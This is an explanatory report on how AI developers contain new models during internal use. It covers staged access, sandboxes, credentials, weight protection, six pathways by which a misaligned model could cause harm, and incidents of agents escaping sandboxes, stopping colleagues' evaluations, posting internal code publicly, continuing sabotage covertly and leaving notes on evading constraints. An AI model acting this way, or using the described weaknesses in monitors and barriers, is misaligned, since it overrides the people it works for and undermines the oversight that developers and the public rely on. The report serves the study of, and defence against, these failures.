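# Containing a newly built AI model: isolated testing and the widening of access inside a company

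## What happens to a new AI model between training and release?

The companies that build the most capable AI models use them in-house before anyone outside can. This period lasts weeks or months, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide for company safety teams by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. Throughout this period, the developer has to decide how much access to allow. It can keep the model in a sandbox, a computing environment wholly or partly cut off from the internet and the company's other systems. It can let a few researchers try the model, or let every employee use it on real code and data. Containment means all the measures that limit what a model can reach or affect while its developer trains, tests and uses it. Most developers loosen these limits in steps, which is called staged access, and the model must pass a check, called a gate, before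 moving to the next step.

In one recent case, Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, gave its staff access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a one-day safety review. It announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, but did not make it available to the public. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's published account of the model's tests and risks, only a small number of partner organisations got access, for defensive cybersecurity work.

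During the six weeks in between, the model was deployed internally. Internal deployment means that the developer's own staff or systems use a model for real work, whether or not it is later released to outsiders. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect that companies will keep a growing number of their most advanced systems in-house, possibly for the systems' whole working lives.

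### From training to a model that can act

A trained model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. In the first phase, pretraining, software feeds the model huge amounts of text and adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. Post-training then turns this predictor into an assistant with a certain character, a way of answering, and a tendency to refuse some requests. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on suitable hardware, even without the developer's permission, so the developer has to worry about theft of the weights as well as what the model itself might do.

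Much of post-training now consists of reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software shifts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. If the task is to repair a program, the grader might run the program and count the errors. For a task like this, the model needs tools to edit files and run code, and somewhere to use them.

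An agent is a model that works through tools over many steps. The model writes a request for an action, such as running a command or sending a message. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result, which the model uses to write its next request. What an agent can affect therefore depends on what that software connects to and which accounts and passwords it can reach. This usually involves two computers, one that runs the model and one that the model operates. Anthropic keeps them separate in its sandbox tests. The computer that runs the model holds its weights and is much more heavily protected, and a model that breaks out of the other computer does not gain access to its own weights by doing so.

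Developers save versions of a model's weights during training. These snapshots, or checkpoints, can differ a good deal in ability and behaviour, so "the model" between training and release is a family of related models. Anthropic's staff, for example, started using an early version of Mythos Preview in February. The company adjusted the training at several points in response to misbehaviour in earlier versions, and it describes the final version as greatly improved.

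Developers learn what a given snapshot is like by running planned tests called evaluations. Some measure what a model can do, such as whether it can find and exploit a flaw in a web browser, and others measure how it tends to behave. *How we measure alignment*, from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, lists behavioural tests that check whether agents get around an explicit denial, conceal the obstacles that stopped them from finishing a task, exceed their permissions, or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. Each test uses fixed tasks and fixed criteria for judging the responses, so that the company can compare one model generation with the next. OpenAI acknowledges that nobody can put a model into every situation it might meet, so the tests serve as proxies for the situations nobody has tried.

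When a model refuses to answer a question about growing a virus, testers can't tell whether it knows the answer. Developers therefore also make a "helpful-only" version without the safeguards, so for some weeks a company has a model that is more useful to a criminal than any it intends to sell. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran its automated chemical and biological tests on several snapshots and on a helpful-only version, and reported the highest score among them. For trials with human experts, which take longer, it used a helpful-only version of an earlier snapshot and argued from the automated scores that this version was about as capable as Mythos Preview.

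### The usual order of access

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages. In the research stage, the company trains, tests and uses models in sandboxes. In internal deployment, its employees use them for practical work, and in external deployment, other people and organisations get access to them. The company conducts a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Combining the practices of several companies gives a more detailed division into eight steps.

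| Step | Who has access | What the model can touch | What a mistake could affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | Training software and the researchers who run it | Practice tasks, with their tools, on machines in the cluster | The training run, and other systems if the barriers leak |
| Isolated evaluation | Evaluation staff and automated test programs | A sandbox with imitation files, accounts and services | The test results, and other systems if the barriers leak |
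| Small test group | A few chosen researchers and security staff | Whatever tools the testers set up | The testers' own machines and data |
| Limited staff use | Selected teams | Those teams' code and documents | The teams' work, and anything their accounts can open |
| Company-wide use with tools | Most employees, and automated systems that call the model | Code repositories, staff chat, internal infrastructure, the internet | The company's products, security and research, and outsiders |
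| Outside testers | Government bodies and independent evaluators | Test environments, sometimes internal records | The testers' systems, and the secrecy of the developer's work |
| Selected customers | Vetted organisations | The customers' own code and systems | Those customers and whoever depends on them |
| Public | Anyone who signs up | Whatever users connect it to | Users and third parties everywhere |

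In the first two steps, training and evaluation, a model works on set tasks inside a closed environment. The results change the model's weights in training but not in evaluation. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) lists "agentic sampling for model training and evaluation" among the research jobs that OpenAI runs on its own infrastructure. This means running models as agents to collect attempts that the models learn from or that testers score. A model can therefore have a command line and a file system well before any employee has asked it a practical question. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, partly because it does not yet have enough evidence at this stage about how a model behaves to rely on good behaviour.

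Restrictions on a training cluster can also keep outsiders out. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has set up highly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. Their stated purpose is to make it harder for hackers to steal the weights and the company's methods. The same equipment can guard against both theft and the model's own actions, but a cluster that does one well won't necessarily do the other well.

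A model's reach grows most when staff start to use it with tools. At OpenAI, employees can give an internally deployed model access to the internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The volume of use also grows. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. They also estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. At that volume, colleagues will not read most of what an agent does, so checking it all would require other software.

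Two mishaps with early versions of Mythos Preview show that a mistake at this step can disrupt work inside the company or have effects outside it, even when the user is an employee. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation job that was no longer useful, and it stopped all similar evaluations that anyone at the company was running, despite specific warnings to be careful. In the other, an employee wanted help preparing code-related material for internal use, and the model posted it on a public web page. Anthropic classes both as reckless attempts to finish the assigned task, with no hidden purpose.

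Access then widens to testers outside the company. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to external groups, including government organisations, to examine the risks of cyberattacks, weapons development, harmful manipulation and humans losing control of the system. Selected customers get access next, and in 2026 several developers paused at that stage. In June, OpenAI shared GPT-5.6 with only a small group of partners, as the Trump administration had recommended. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that the government would approve access one customer at a time, according to McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reports that Google opened Gemini 4 Argon first to vetted cybersecurity experts and gave the US government early access.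 Google said it was worried that hackers would misuse the model.

Access can also be withdrawn after it has been widened. In June 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News, Washington briefly forced Anthropic to suspend access to Claude models that it had already released to the public. A company can do this if it runs the model on its own servers, but not once it has published the weights.

### Overlaps and exceptions

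A model doesn't have to go through these steps one at a time. Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic let staff use a snapshot as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready, so the snapshot went more or less straight from the second step to the fifth. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic added a day of testing by a small group. Some outside pilot users also received early versions, so training, staff use and outside use all happened during the same weeks.

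Outside testers are sixth in the table, but they may start near the beginning. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a programme, announced in November 2026, that brings four independent organisations into the company's labs. They can receive checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each needs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire is to analyse models while they are still training. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will see some models that the public has not seen.

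A company can also widen access by purpose, so the number of people using a model is a poor measure of how far access has widened. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Under such a rule, the sales team might be able to use a new model in its first week, while researchers could not yet use it to develop its successor. The article also says that Anthropic had delayed the "full" internal deployment of one model, which suggests that some more limited use was already under way.

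Outsiders cannot easily check how closely a company follows its own order of steps. Stix and colleagues quote the International AI Safety Report's remark that very little is publicly known about internal deployments, and add that an in-house system may have different safeguards and permissions from the public version. The disclosures of 2026 have added somewhat to public knowledge, but they are still mostly companies' accounts of themselves.

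### Earlier staged releases: GPT-2 and GPT-4

AI companies were holding models back before they released agents. In 2019 OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, which it called a staged release: 124 million weights in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. The first three stages gave everybody access to weaker versions of the system, and the intervals gave people time to notice problems before a stronger version came out. Because OpenAI published the weights themselves, it couldn't take back any of the four releases.

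OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. It used the seven months between to test and adjust the model with help from outside experts, and kept the weights on servers under its control. This interval isn't directly comparable to the six weeks for Mythos Preview, which began with the first wide staff use of an early version and ended with an announcement to a few partners, so the difference doesn't show that developers have become hastier. The models also worked differently, since GPT-4 at its release mostly produced text that a person would read and decide whether to act on, whereas a 2026 agent with a staff account can take actions itself.

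### What isolation prevents and what it holds up

An agent without a network connection cannot post a company's code on a public website, even if the developer has misjudged the agent's character. But isolation also limits what the developer can learn. Anthropic found that its automated behavioural tests struggled to imitate long sessions on networked computers, the setting in which early versions of Mythos Preview behaved worst. Isolation delays work too. Claude made more than 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, and staff also used it to run experiments, prepare training data and automate safety audits, according to Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, an account of the company's stock-market filing. The previous model can continue this work while the new one is in a sandbox, but the developer goes without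 the new model's improvements for as long as the isolation lasts, and those improvements are largest for the models whose abilities give the most reason for caution.

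## Why isolate a model that only staff can use?

Safety policies at the leading AI companies long concentrated on dangers that arise only once the public can use a model, such as a stranger getting its help to build a weapon. The policies therefore called for tests shortly before a model's release. In January 2025, METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that tests timed to a public release come too late.

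METR argued that a powerful AI model can harm people who never use it, and that the danger begins as soon as the model exists. Someone may steal it, an employee may misuse it, or it may pursue a goal that its developer never intended, even during training. Testing before sale suits cars and children's toys because the main risk falls on the buyer. For AI, METR wanted earlier precautions, like those that researchers who study dangerous pathogens have to take long before any product reaches a customer. It said companies should test for dangerous abilities before wide staff use at the latest, and secure a model's weights before developing anything stronger. METR would also keep the tests before release, because they can still stop outsiders from abusing a model.

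Eighteen months later, models that OpenAI was testing in-house escaped their sandbox and broke into a database at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compares such accidents to a new aeroplane crashing onto people during a test flight.

Internal use can also be riskier than public use of a similar model. Stix and colleagues point to three differences. The in-house version may have weaker safeguards and wider permissions than the one customers get. Some employees, and some of the company's other AI systems, have privileged access to it. The company also uses it for its most valuable work, particularly research on future models. These differences compound one another. A model that never refuses is much more worrying if it can edit the code that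 trains its successor than if it only answers a tester's written questions.

According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), staff used Mythos Preview in research, model training, security and work on safeguards, sometimes without anyone watching closely. Although the model could not manage access permissions, it had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions that Anthropic worries about, and the company says it cannot rule out any of them based on limited access alone.

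### Theft and misuse by insiders

Theft of the weights and misuse by an employee both require a person with bad intentions, and the model's good behaviour prevents neither. METR points out that a company can end the risks of staff use by stopping that use, but the finished weights can still be stolen, and remain worth stealing, for as long as the company keeps them. A sandbox does little to prevent theft because the weights are stored outside it.

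Anthropic designed its protection of Mythos Preview's weights to stop criminals, other non-state attackers, and employees with little access. The protection does not yet cover states that can exploit previously unknown software flaws. It also does not cover determined insiders who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights.

An insider may also use the model for their own ends rather than take its weights directly. Transformer describes an employee who gets a well-behaved model to hand its own weights to a foreign government, or who strips out its safety filters and uses it to run a massive cyberattack. With a helpful-only version, that employee would have no filters to remove. An obedient model may even make misuse easier because it does what the employee asks.

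METR is also concerned about people who break no rules, and doubts that society wants a few individuals to decide in secret how to use extremely powerful systems. Stix and colleagues develop this concern into a scenario in which a company's models speed up its own research until it has enough unchecked power to disrupt democratic institutions. They have in mind systems well beyond those of 2025, so the scenario is a forecast that is hard to test. As a remedy, they propose giving employees access according to what their work requires, and possibly according to their security clearance.

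### Six ways a model could do lasting harm

Anthropic's April assessment covered misalignment, which broadly means that a model acts against its developer's intentions, and left out deliberate misuse and honest mistakes. Anthropic examined six pathways by which a misaligned model inside the company could make a later catastrophe more likely. On each pathway, the model has to attempt something harmful and succeed, so Anthropic assesses the attempt and its success separately.

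Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview may be capable of every task the pathways require if it has enough computing time, no monitoring and the chance to fail and try again, but doubts that it could do them in secret and get them right first time. In a test called SHADE-Arena, a model gets an ordinary job and a secret side task, and succeeds if it completes the side task undetected. When models reasoned at length in writing, the success rate was about 0 per cent for earlier models and about 3.8 per cent for Mythos Preview. The test did not include the pathways' own tasks, such as copying weights out of the company, so the figure is only a rough guide to the model's ability to act covertly.

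The model would also need a motive, in the loose sense of a tendency to act towards some end. Anthropic lists reasons to expect no major harm and grades each one, none higher than "moderate". It does not give each pathway its own risk level.

| Pathway | Reasons graded moderate | Reasons graded weak |
|---|---|---|
| Diffuse underperformance on safety research | The model probably lacks the tendency; staff still check its work | Monitoring; training that rewards good work on similar tasks |
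| Targeted undermining of safety research | The model probably lacks the tendency; monitoring | Staff still check its work |
| Backdoors in code | The model probably lacks the tendency; monitoring; other security tools | None |
| Poisoned training data | The model probably lacks the tendency | Data review and monitoring; better checks in future |
| Escape with its own weights | The model probably lacks the tendency; an escaped model could do limited harm | Monitoring of internal use; security around the weights |
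| Hidden deployment inside the company | The model probably would not use the deployment for harm | The model probably lacks the tendency to start one; monitoring; checks on computing use |

Underperforming on safety research takes the least skill. The model would write buggy code, report false data or spend too long on unpromising ideas, and any one lapse would look like an ordinary error. To cause much damage, it would have to do this very often without seeming worse at safety research than its other work would predict. It would therefore need a lasting motive, such as a tendency to hold back on research that could lead people to limit its power.

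Anthropic's main argument is that the more harm a model does by underperforming, the more likely researchers are to notice, because they pay close attention to the quality of its work. If a project is a main priority for at least one employee, Anthropic expects that underperformance would not lead to a fundamentally wrong conclusion. It also expects that building a particular experiment or safeguard would take at most four times as long. That is still a long delay, and the safeguard may not be ready until after the model that needed it has arrived. Monitoring adds little, because a model can hold back without mentioning it in its reasoning.

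To undermine safety research with a few well-chosen acts, the model would have to recognise which experiments matter, then plant a damaging bug or tamper with a result so that researchers drew the opposite conclusion. It might do this because of a consistent aim or a lapse in an unusual situation, though a lapse would have to coincide with an important opportunity. Anthropic is more confident in monitoring here. Staff could reverse most of the damage if they found it reasonably soon, and one discovery would prompt a search for similar cases. Anthropic expects monitoring to work less well when the model suggests hypotheses or interprets results.

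One risk is that Mythos Preview plants a backdoor, a hidden weakness that would later let a future misaligned model into a computer system. That model would have to find the weakness easily while people missed it. The backdoor would be useful only in a narrow range of cases, because a successor far more capable than people would probably need little help. Mythos Preview would also need considerable strategic skill or many attempts, and some lasting interest in helping later models. Tests that gave it tempting opportunities in important internal code found no such behaviour. Code that affects security is also reviewed more consistently than early research code, and other tools monitor network traffic.

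Anthropic uses Mythos Preview to generate data, so the model could try to poison the training of later models. It would have to alter enough examples to change a successor's goals, make each one look innocent, and keep the suspicious total too small to prompt an investigation. A single session can't produce enough data, so the motive would have to persist across many sessions, and Anthropic has seen essentially no sign of such a motive. The other defences are weak. Automatic filters cover much but not all of the training data, and data for training automated monitors usually gets less strict review. Part of Anthropic's case also depends on catching a poisoned successor with better audit tools that it has yet to develop.

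In an escape, the model would copy its weights to an outside server, then pay for or steal the computing power to keep running there without monitoring. Starting an escape would take planning, knowledge of Anthropic's systems and several highly suspicious actions. Sustaining one is probably near or beyond the limit of what Mythos Preview can do. Anthropic thinks the model would most likely escape as an extreme way around an obstacle in a difficult task, though it could also do so out of a drive for independence.

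Anthropic also judges that a model's escape would have less potential for major harm than most of the other pathways, and that catching an attempted escape might reduce risk more than a successful one would increase it. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, rejects a similar argument in the company's August assessment. He sees no reason to presume that the escape of its newer internal model would be anything other than "quite bad". Anthropic acknowledges that an escaped copy would give thieves another place to steal the weights from, perhaps a less secure one.

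In a hidden deployment, the model would start a lasting copy of itself on Anthropic's own computers with reduced safeguards. It would then have to work there undetected for a sustained period, although even one successful launch could have serious consequences. A model might do this for a reason as trivial as getting around a missing permission or a service's usage limit. For that reason, this is the only pathway where Anthropic treats the model's apparent lack of the tendency as weak reassurance. Anthropic is more confident that such a copy would not go on to do harm. The chips that run large models are also valuable enough that many employees might notice and investigate unexplained use.

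In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed eight pathways, including sabotage of research at other AI developers and of decisions in major governments. The April assessment left out pathways that depend on outside use, because so few outsiders had access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic used the longer list again in August, and thezvi finds it useful but doubts that ruling out the listed dangers rules out the unlisted ones. A company will have prepared for the threats it has thought hard about, so its readiness for them is a poor guide to how it would handle an unexpected one.

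### A model that helps build the next one

Four of the six pathways work through the research, code or data that shape later models, so they become more serious as companies use AI for more of that work. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, and by July 2026 the share of OpenAI's computing power used for writing internal AI code had grown a hundredfold in six months, according to Transformer.

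A model's wrong answer to a customer often harms only that customer, but a flaw in training software can affect every model the company trains with it, and each of those may write code or generate data for the next. While Anthropic was training Mythos Preview, for example, a technical error gave the software that computes rewards access to the model's written reasoning in about 8 per cent of its reinforcement learning episodes. Anthropic generally avoids this because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to leave things out of it. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic does not know how much it changed Mythos Preview's reasoning. The error was accidental, but a model that planted a similar flaw on purpose could have changed three models before anyone noticed.

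Models also check the work of other models. At the time of the April assessment, an earlier Claude model reviewed proposed changes to Anthropic's code, and staff increasingly used Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in the company's sandboxes. Anthropic thought these searches made an escape from a sandbox less likely, provided that the model was not consistently holding back. Quiet underperformance, one of the six pathways, could therefore weaken the isolation that guards against the other five.

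Anthropic's estimate of the danger depends on how much work people delegate to models. If models could not reliably do complex technical work and people were heavily involved in reviewing their output, Anthropic would consider serious harm very unlikely. It becomes more concerned as models take on work with as little oversight as a senior engineer gets. By serious harm it means something very large, such as raising the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more.

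Some of the models that do this work may never get the tests that are timed to public release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an internal "Model 2" in August 2026 that it had no plans to release. Its staff used the model heavily for coding, data generation and work as an agent. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered gains in ability.

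### Misbehaviour in the service of the task

Most mishaps so far look less sinister than these pathways. In those involving early versions of Mythos Preview, the model typically overstepped to finish its task, and usually did so openly. Anthropic's automated review found dishonesty about such actions, or attempts to make them harder to notice, in fewer than two responses in a million, all from earlier versions of the model. The company found no evidence of a hidden goal behind them. thezvi, who criticises much of Anthropic's reasoning, agrees that severe misalignment across a broad range of situations would very likely have been noticed.

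This is good evidence against some of the pathways. A model would need a purpose that lasts from one session to the next to poison a successor's training data or deliberately underperform across thousands of research tasks, and eagerness to finish the current task is not such a purpose. A model that breaks a rule openly also leaves a record for staff to find.

It is weaker evidence against the others. Anthropic accepts that a workaround could leave a permanent hole in its security, or that a model could set up a hidden deployment just to avoid a permissions limit, though it thinks both unlikely. An attacker could exploit the hole equally well whatever the reason for it. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) likewise concludes that a developer can lose control of a model even when there is no strong evidence that the model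 has a coherent hidden goal.

In tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview did not begin sabotage on its own. The testers also gave it tasks in which the earlier reasoning and actions were already leading towards sabotage. It continued twice as often as its predecessors did, and did so covertly in most of these cases. An attacker's instructions or a careless prompt could put a model in that position during real work.

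A task can also lead a model to develop aims beyond the task itself. Transformer suggests that a model might conclude it has to preserve itself to carry out its instructions, and then reduce oversight in small steps. It cites a Reuters report that an internal OpenAI model left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could free themselves from the company's constraints. If the notes were meant for future versions, the model was already acting for reasons beyond its current task.

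Anthropic also argues that a model with a hidden goal would probably have revealed it by now, because its models are poor at keeping secrets. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, identifies this as the central claim of the August assessment, in which Anthropic treats the lack of evidence for hidden goals as evidence that there are none. That inference works only if the company would notice the evidence. thezvi is sceptical, since Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests only when it reviewed old records after the trouble at OpenAI. The company concedes that many of its other claims would fail if its models turned out to be good at concealment.

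In April, Anthropic called the overall risk from Mythos Preview's misalignment very low, though higher than for earlier models. In July, it still described the risk from its most capable public model as very low. It raised the rating to "low" in August and kept it there for its next models. Anthropic had not found a hidden goal in the meantime, but it explains in the system card for Mythos 5.1 that it was more uncertain after the incidents in cybersecurity tests.

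Anthropic does not expect better behaviour alone to keep the risk down. It considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far and also its riskiest, and compared it to an expert mountain guide who leads clients up more dangerous climbs than a novice would attempt. Verma and Tkeshelashvili object that climbers can choose to stay off the mountain, whereas the public is more like passengers on an aircraft with AI for an engine. Anthropic would give a much more capable model a worse risk rating even if it misbehaved in the same ways and no more often.

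## What barriers and monitors contain a model under test?

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) splits the risk of giving an agent access into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood. Barriers limit the possible damage, which has grown because agents are more capable and staff give them more access. In May 2025 Anthropic would have immediately rejected the idea of giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but a year later such access was routine.

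Tests of hacking ability depend most on these barriers, because testers sometimes lower a model's safeguards to measure its underlying ability, as OpenAI (2026) explained on 4 August. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI measured how readily a model attacks the systems around it while working on ExploitGym, a set of very difficult hacking exercises. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT. The sandbox may therefore have to hold a model far more likely to attack it than the version customers will use.

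### Isolated workloads and networks

OpenAI uses virtual machines in the cloud to run the programs that a model under test writes. Software divides a physical computer into several virtual machines, each with its own files and memory, and testers can delete one when the test ends. The protection depends on how well this software keeps the virtual machines apart. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company moved its high-risk internal hacking tests to stronger isolation that summer.

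OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for any workload that runs code written by a model or from another untrusted source, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). The rule also covers ordinary software that a model's output could compromise. For example, the company's own engineers may have written a grading program, but the program has to open whatever file the model submits. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists a similar measure, processing untrusted inputs only inside sandboxes, among possible extra protections for capable models.

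Network isolation determines which other computers a sandbox can contact. Anthropic's computing clusters block all outbound traffic by default, so an outbound connection works only if someone has deliberately allowed it. For hacking tests by outside partners, the company wants the sandbox to have only one outside connection, to the interface that carries messages to and from the model. The partner should check this arrangement before every evaluation.

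Anthropic adopted these rules after incidents it reported in July, in which an outside tester's environment had internet access by mistake. Anthropic concluded that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the correct configuration of that environment. It now asks partners to have the model examine the sandbox's settings for weaknesses and then try to escape. People closely supervise this test, which runs without an internet connection and ideally inside a second sandbox, and the model is told to stop and report if it gets out. Partners should also confirm that each exercise has a solution, because agents often look for another way to finish when a target is offline or a task is impossible, which makes them more likely to stray outside the test.

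The wording of the task can also act as a barrier. Anthropic wants every prompt to name the permitted targets and actions, and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts ("You do not have internet access"). If someone has misconfigured the network, the instruction still applies, but the statement of fact is false, and a model that believes it may mistake a real company's computers for part of the exercise. Instructions only restrain a model that follows them, so they can't replace the other barriers.

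### Tools, credentials and shared services

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model then in development. Under the company's rules, a model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists restricted network and tool access among the stricter controls that followed. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet these controls. Eleven days later a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to environments with the new controls first.

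Restricting tools means giving an agent only the tools its task needs. A model solving mathematics problems may need to run code but not to send email, and without an email tool it can't email the wrong person. Similar care is needed with credentials, which are passwords, keys or similar items that software presents to prove it may use a service. An agent that can read a credential can usually do anything the credential allows, so Anthropic asks its testing partners to keep the keys to the model's interface outside the sandbox.

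A standing privilege is access that an account keeps even when it isn't needed. For example, an engineer who repairs a database twice a year may be able to delete it at any time. The usual remedy is to grant access for a short time and a stated purpose, so that a thief or misbehaving agent that takes over an account can do less with it. OpenAI says it is reducing standing privileges in its research environment. Anthropic has cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data.

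Shared services are a less obvious weakness. Coding tasks often need ready-made software packages, so OpenAI ran an internal package store that its sandboxes could reach even without direct internet access. The store connected workloads that the company meant to keep apart, and the agents in the July incident used it to exchange messages and reach the internet. OpenAI has since removed shared services that it considered potentially vulnerable. Anthropic has also retired some shared services, and it requires its internal services to verify one another's identity before they communicate.

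### Encrypted snapshots and protected weights

A sandbox keeps an agent away from other systems, but the developer also has to keep other people away from the weights. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company added encryption for Astra's checkpoints, which are snapshots of the model saved during training. Encryption scrambles a stored file so that a copy is useless without the key. A training run can produce many checkpoints, and one saved shortly before the end may be almost as capable as the finished model, so it needs nearly the same protection. Encrypting stored files protects a model less while it is running, because the chips have to work with the unencrypted weights.

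Other controls restrict access to the weights. At Anthropic, a second employee must approve any request for access, and only devices that the company manages and has explicitly approved can log in to the systems that hold the weights. Privileged cloud accounts require re-authentication every hour. Anthropic also limits how quickly data can leave sensitive environments, which helps protect the weights because they fill several terabytes. At a hypothetical limit of 100 megabits per second, copying two terabytes would take about 44 hours, giving security staff that long to notice. The limit does not prevent the theft of a password, which is only a few bytes long.

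Google matches the protection of a model's weights to the model's abilities, using security levels from the American research organisation RAND. In version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026, Google recommends a strengthened level 2 for models that could greatly help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. It recommends level 3 once a model has substantially accelerated AI development, and level 4 for a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost.

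Google thinks dangerous cyber abilities alone are unlikely to justify security above the strengthened level 2, because automated defences could adapt after a theft of model weights and tighter security would slow innovation. OpenAI was stricter in August, when it applied its highest safeguards to all cyber-related workloads. The two positions aren't directly comparable, because Google was mainly considering theft, while OpenAI had just seen its own models attack outside systems.

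### Why two barriers can fail together

OpenAI designed its new network controls so that taking over one workload, or one service that supports it, would not by itself give an agent unauthorised access to the internet or to other internal networks.

Suppose a sandbox can contact only a package store, and the store can contact the internet to fetch new packages. The store is then the only barrier between the agent and the internet, so one serious flaw in it is enough to let the agent out. To satisfy the rule, the company needs another control that still blocks the traffic after the store has failed. The rule covers only one failure at a time, so it does not guarantee that an agent will stay inside after compromising two components in a row.

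The second control helps most if it doesn't fail for the same reasons as the first. Imagine two barriers that each fail once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both fail together in 1/100 × 1/100 of attempts, or once in 10,000. Now add a shared fault, such as an administrator's account that controls both barriers, and suppose that it disables both once in 1,000 attempts. The joint failure rate becomes

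0.001 + (0.999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.0011,

or about 1.1 in 1,000. That is eleven times the rate for independent barriers, and the shared fault accounts for about nine-tenths of it.

With these invented figures, making one barrier ten times as reliable reduces the joint rate by only about 8 per cent, while halving the shared fault reduces it by about 45 per cent. Removing shared services and over-powerful accounts is therefore worth engineering time, even when each barrier already looks strong.

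The number of attempts also matters, and Anthropic notes that testers run cyber evaluations many thousands of times. Over 10,000 runs, the independent barriers in the example would fail together about once on average, and the barriers with the shared fault about eleven times. Both figures may be too low, because the calculation treats failures as random. Agents actively look for weaknesses, and a weakness that one agent has found may work for every later agent. No developer has published the failure rates needed to do this calculation for its real barriers.

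### Machines with no outside connection

The strictest form of network isolation is a physically separate, air-gapped facility, where the machines are wired to one another but have no connection to the internet or the company's other networks. After the July incident, in which OpenAI's agents got past ordinary network restrictions, cybersecurity experts told the trade publication CRN that such facilities may become essential for testing the models with the strongest hacking abilities (Alspach, *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*).

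No AI developer appears to have disclosed that it tests its models this way. OpenAI's published measures control what workloads can reach over a network, and Anthropic's standard sandbox for hacking tests keeps its one connection to the model. Anthropic's highly restricted clusters might come closer, but the company says they are meant to prevent theft and has not said that they lack an outside connection. Companies rarely publish the details of their security, so such a facility could exist without the public knowing.

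An air gap would contain an agent that had taken over every machine inside it, because the machines would have no network route out. It would also keep out remote thieves, but it would not stop an employee from carrying out a disk or agents inside from tampering with one another's tests. People would still have to bring in new snapshots, take out results, and check whatever crossed the gap in either direction.

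Testing a large model behind an air gap is difficult mainly because it takes many computers. The model runs on a group of expensive chips, and the agent's sandboxes need more machines. Developers normally share such clusters among many jobs, but chips behind an air gap could be used only for work done there. Automated graders and monitors are often large models too, so they would need chips in the same facility, and they would have to alert people without using a network link to the outside.

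Ordinary coding tasks also assume that missing software packages can be downloaded. With an air gap, staff would have to guess which packages the tests might need, copy them in and keep them up to date. A missing package could make a task impossible, which would make an agent more likely to look for a way around its limits. Tests of web research would suffer more, because a stored copy of some websites can't reproduce the live web. A developer could still use an air gap for a narrow set of dangerous tests and run the rest elsewhere.

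Organisations also use AI on isolated machines for reasons other than testing. Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026) argue in *Securing Intelligence* for air-gapped systems to protect data sovereignty, security and privacy. Running a finished model on private documents is easier than testing a stream of new snapshots, though, because the organisation can prepare the model and its software once and then leave them alone for some time.

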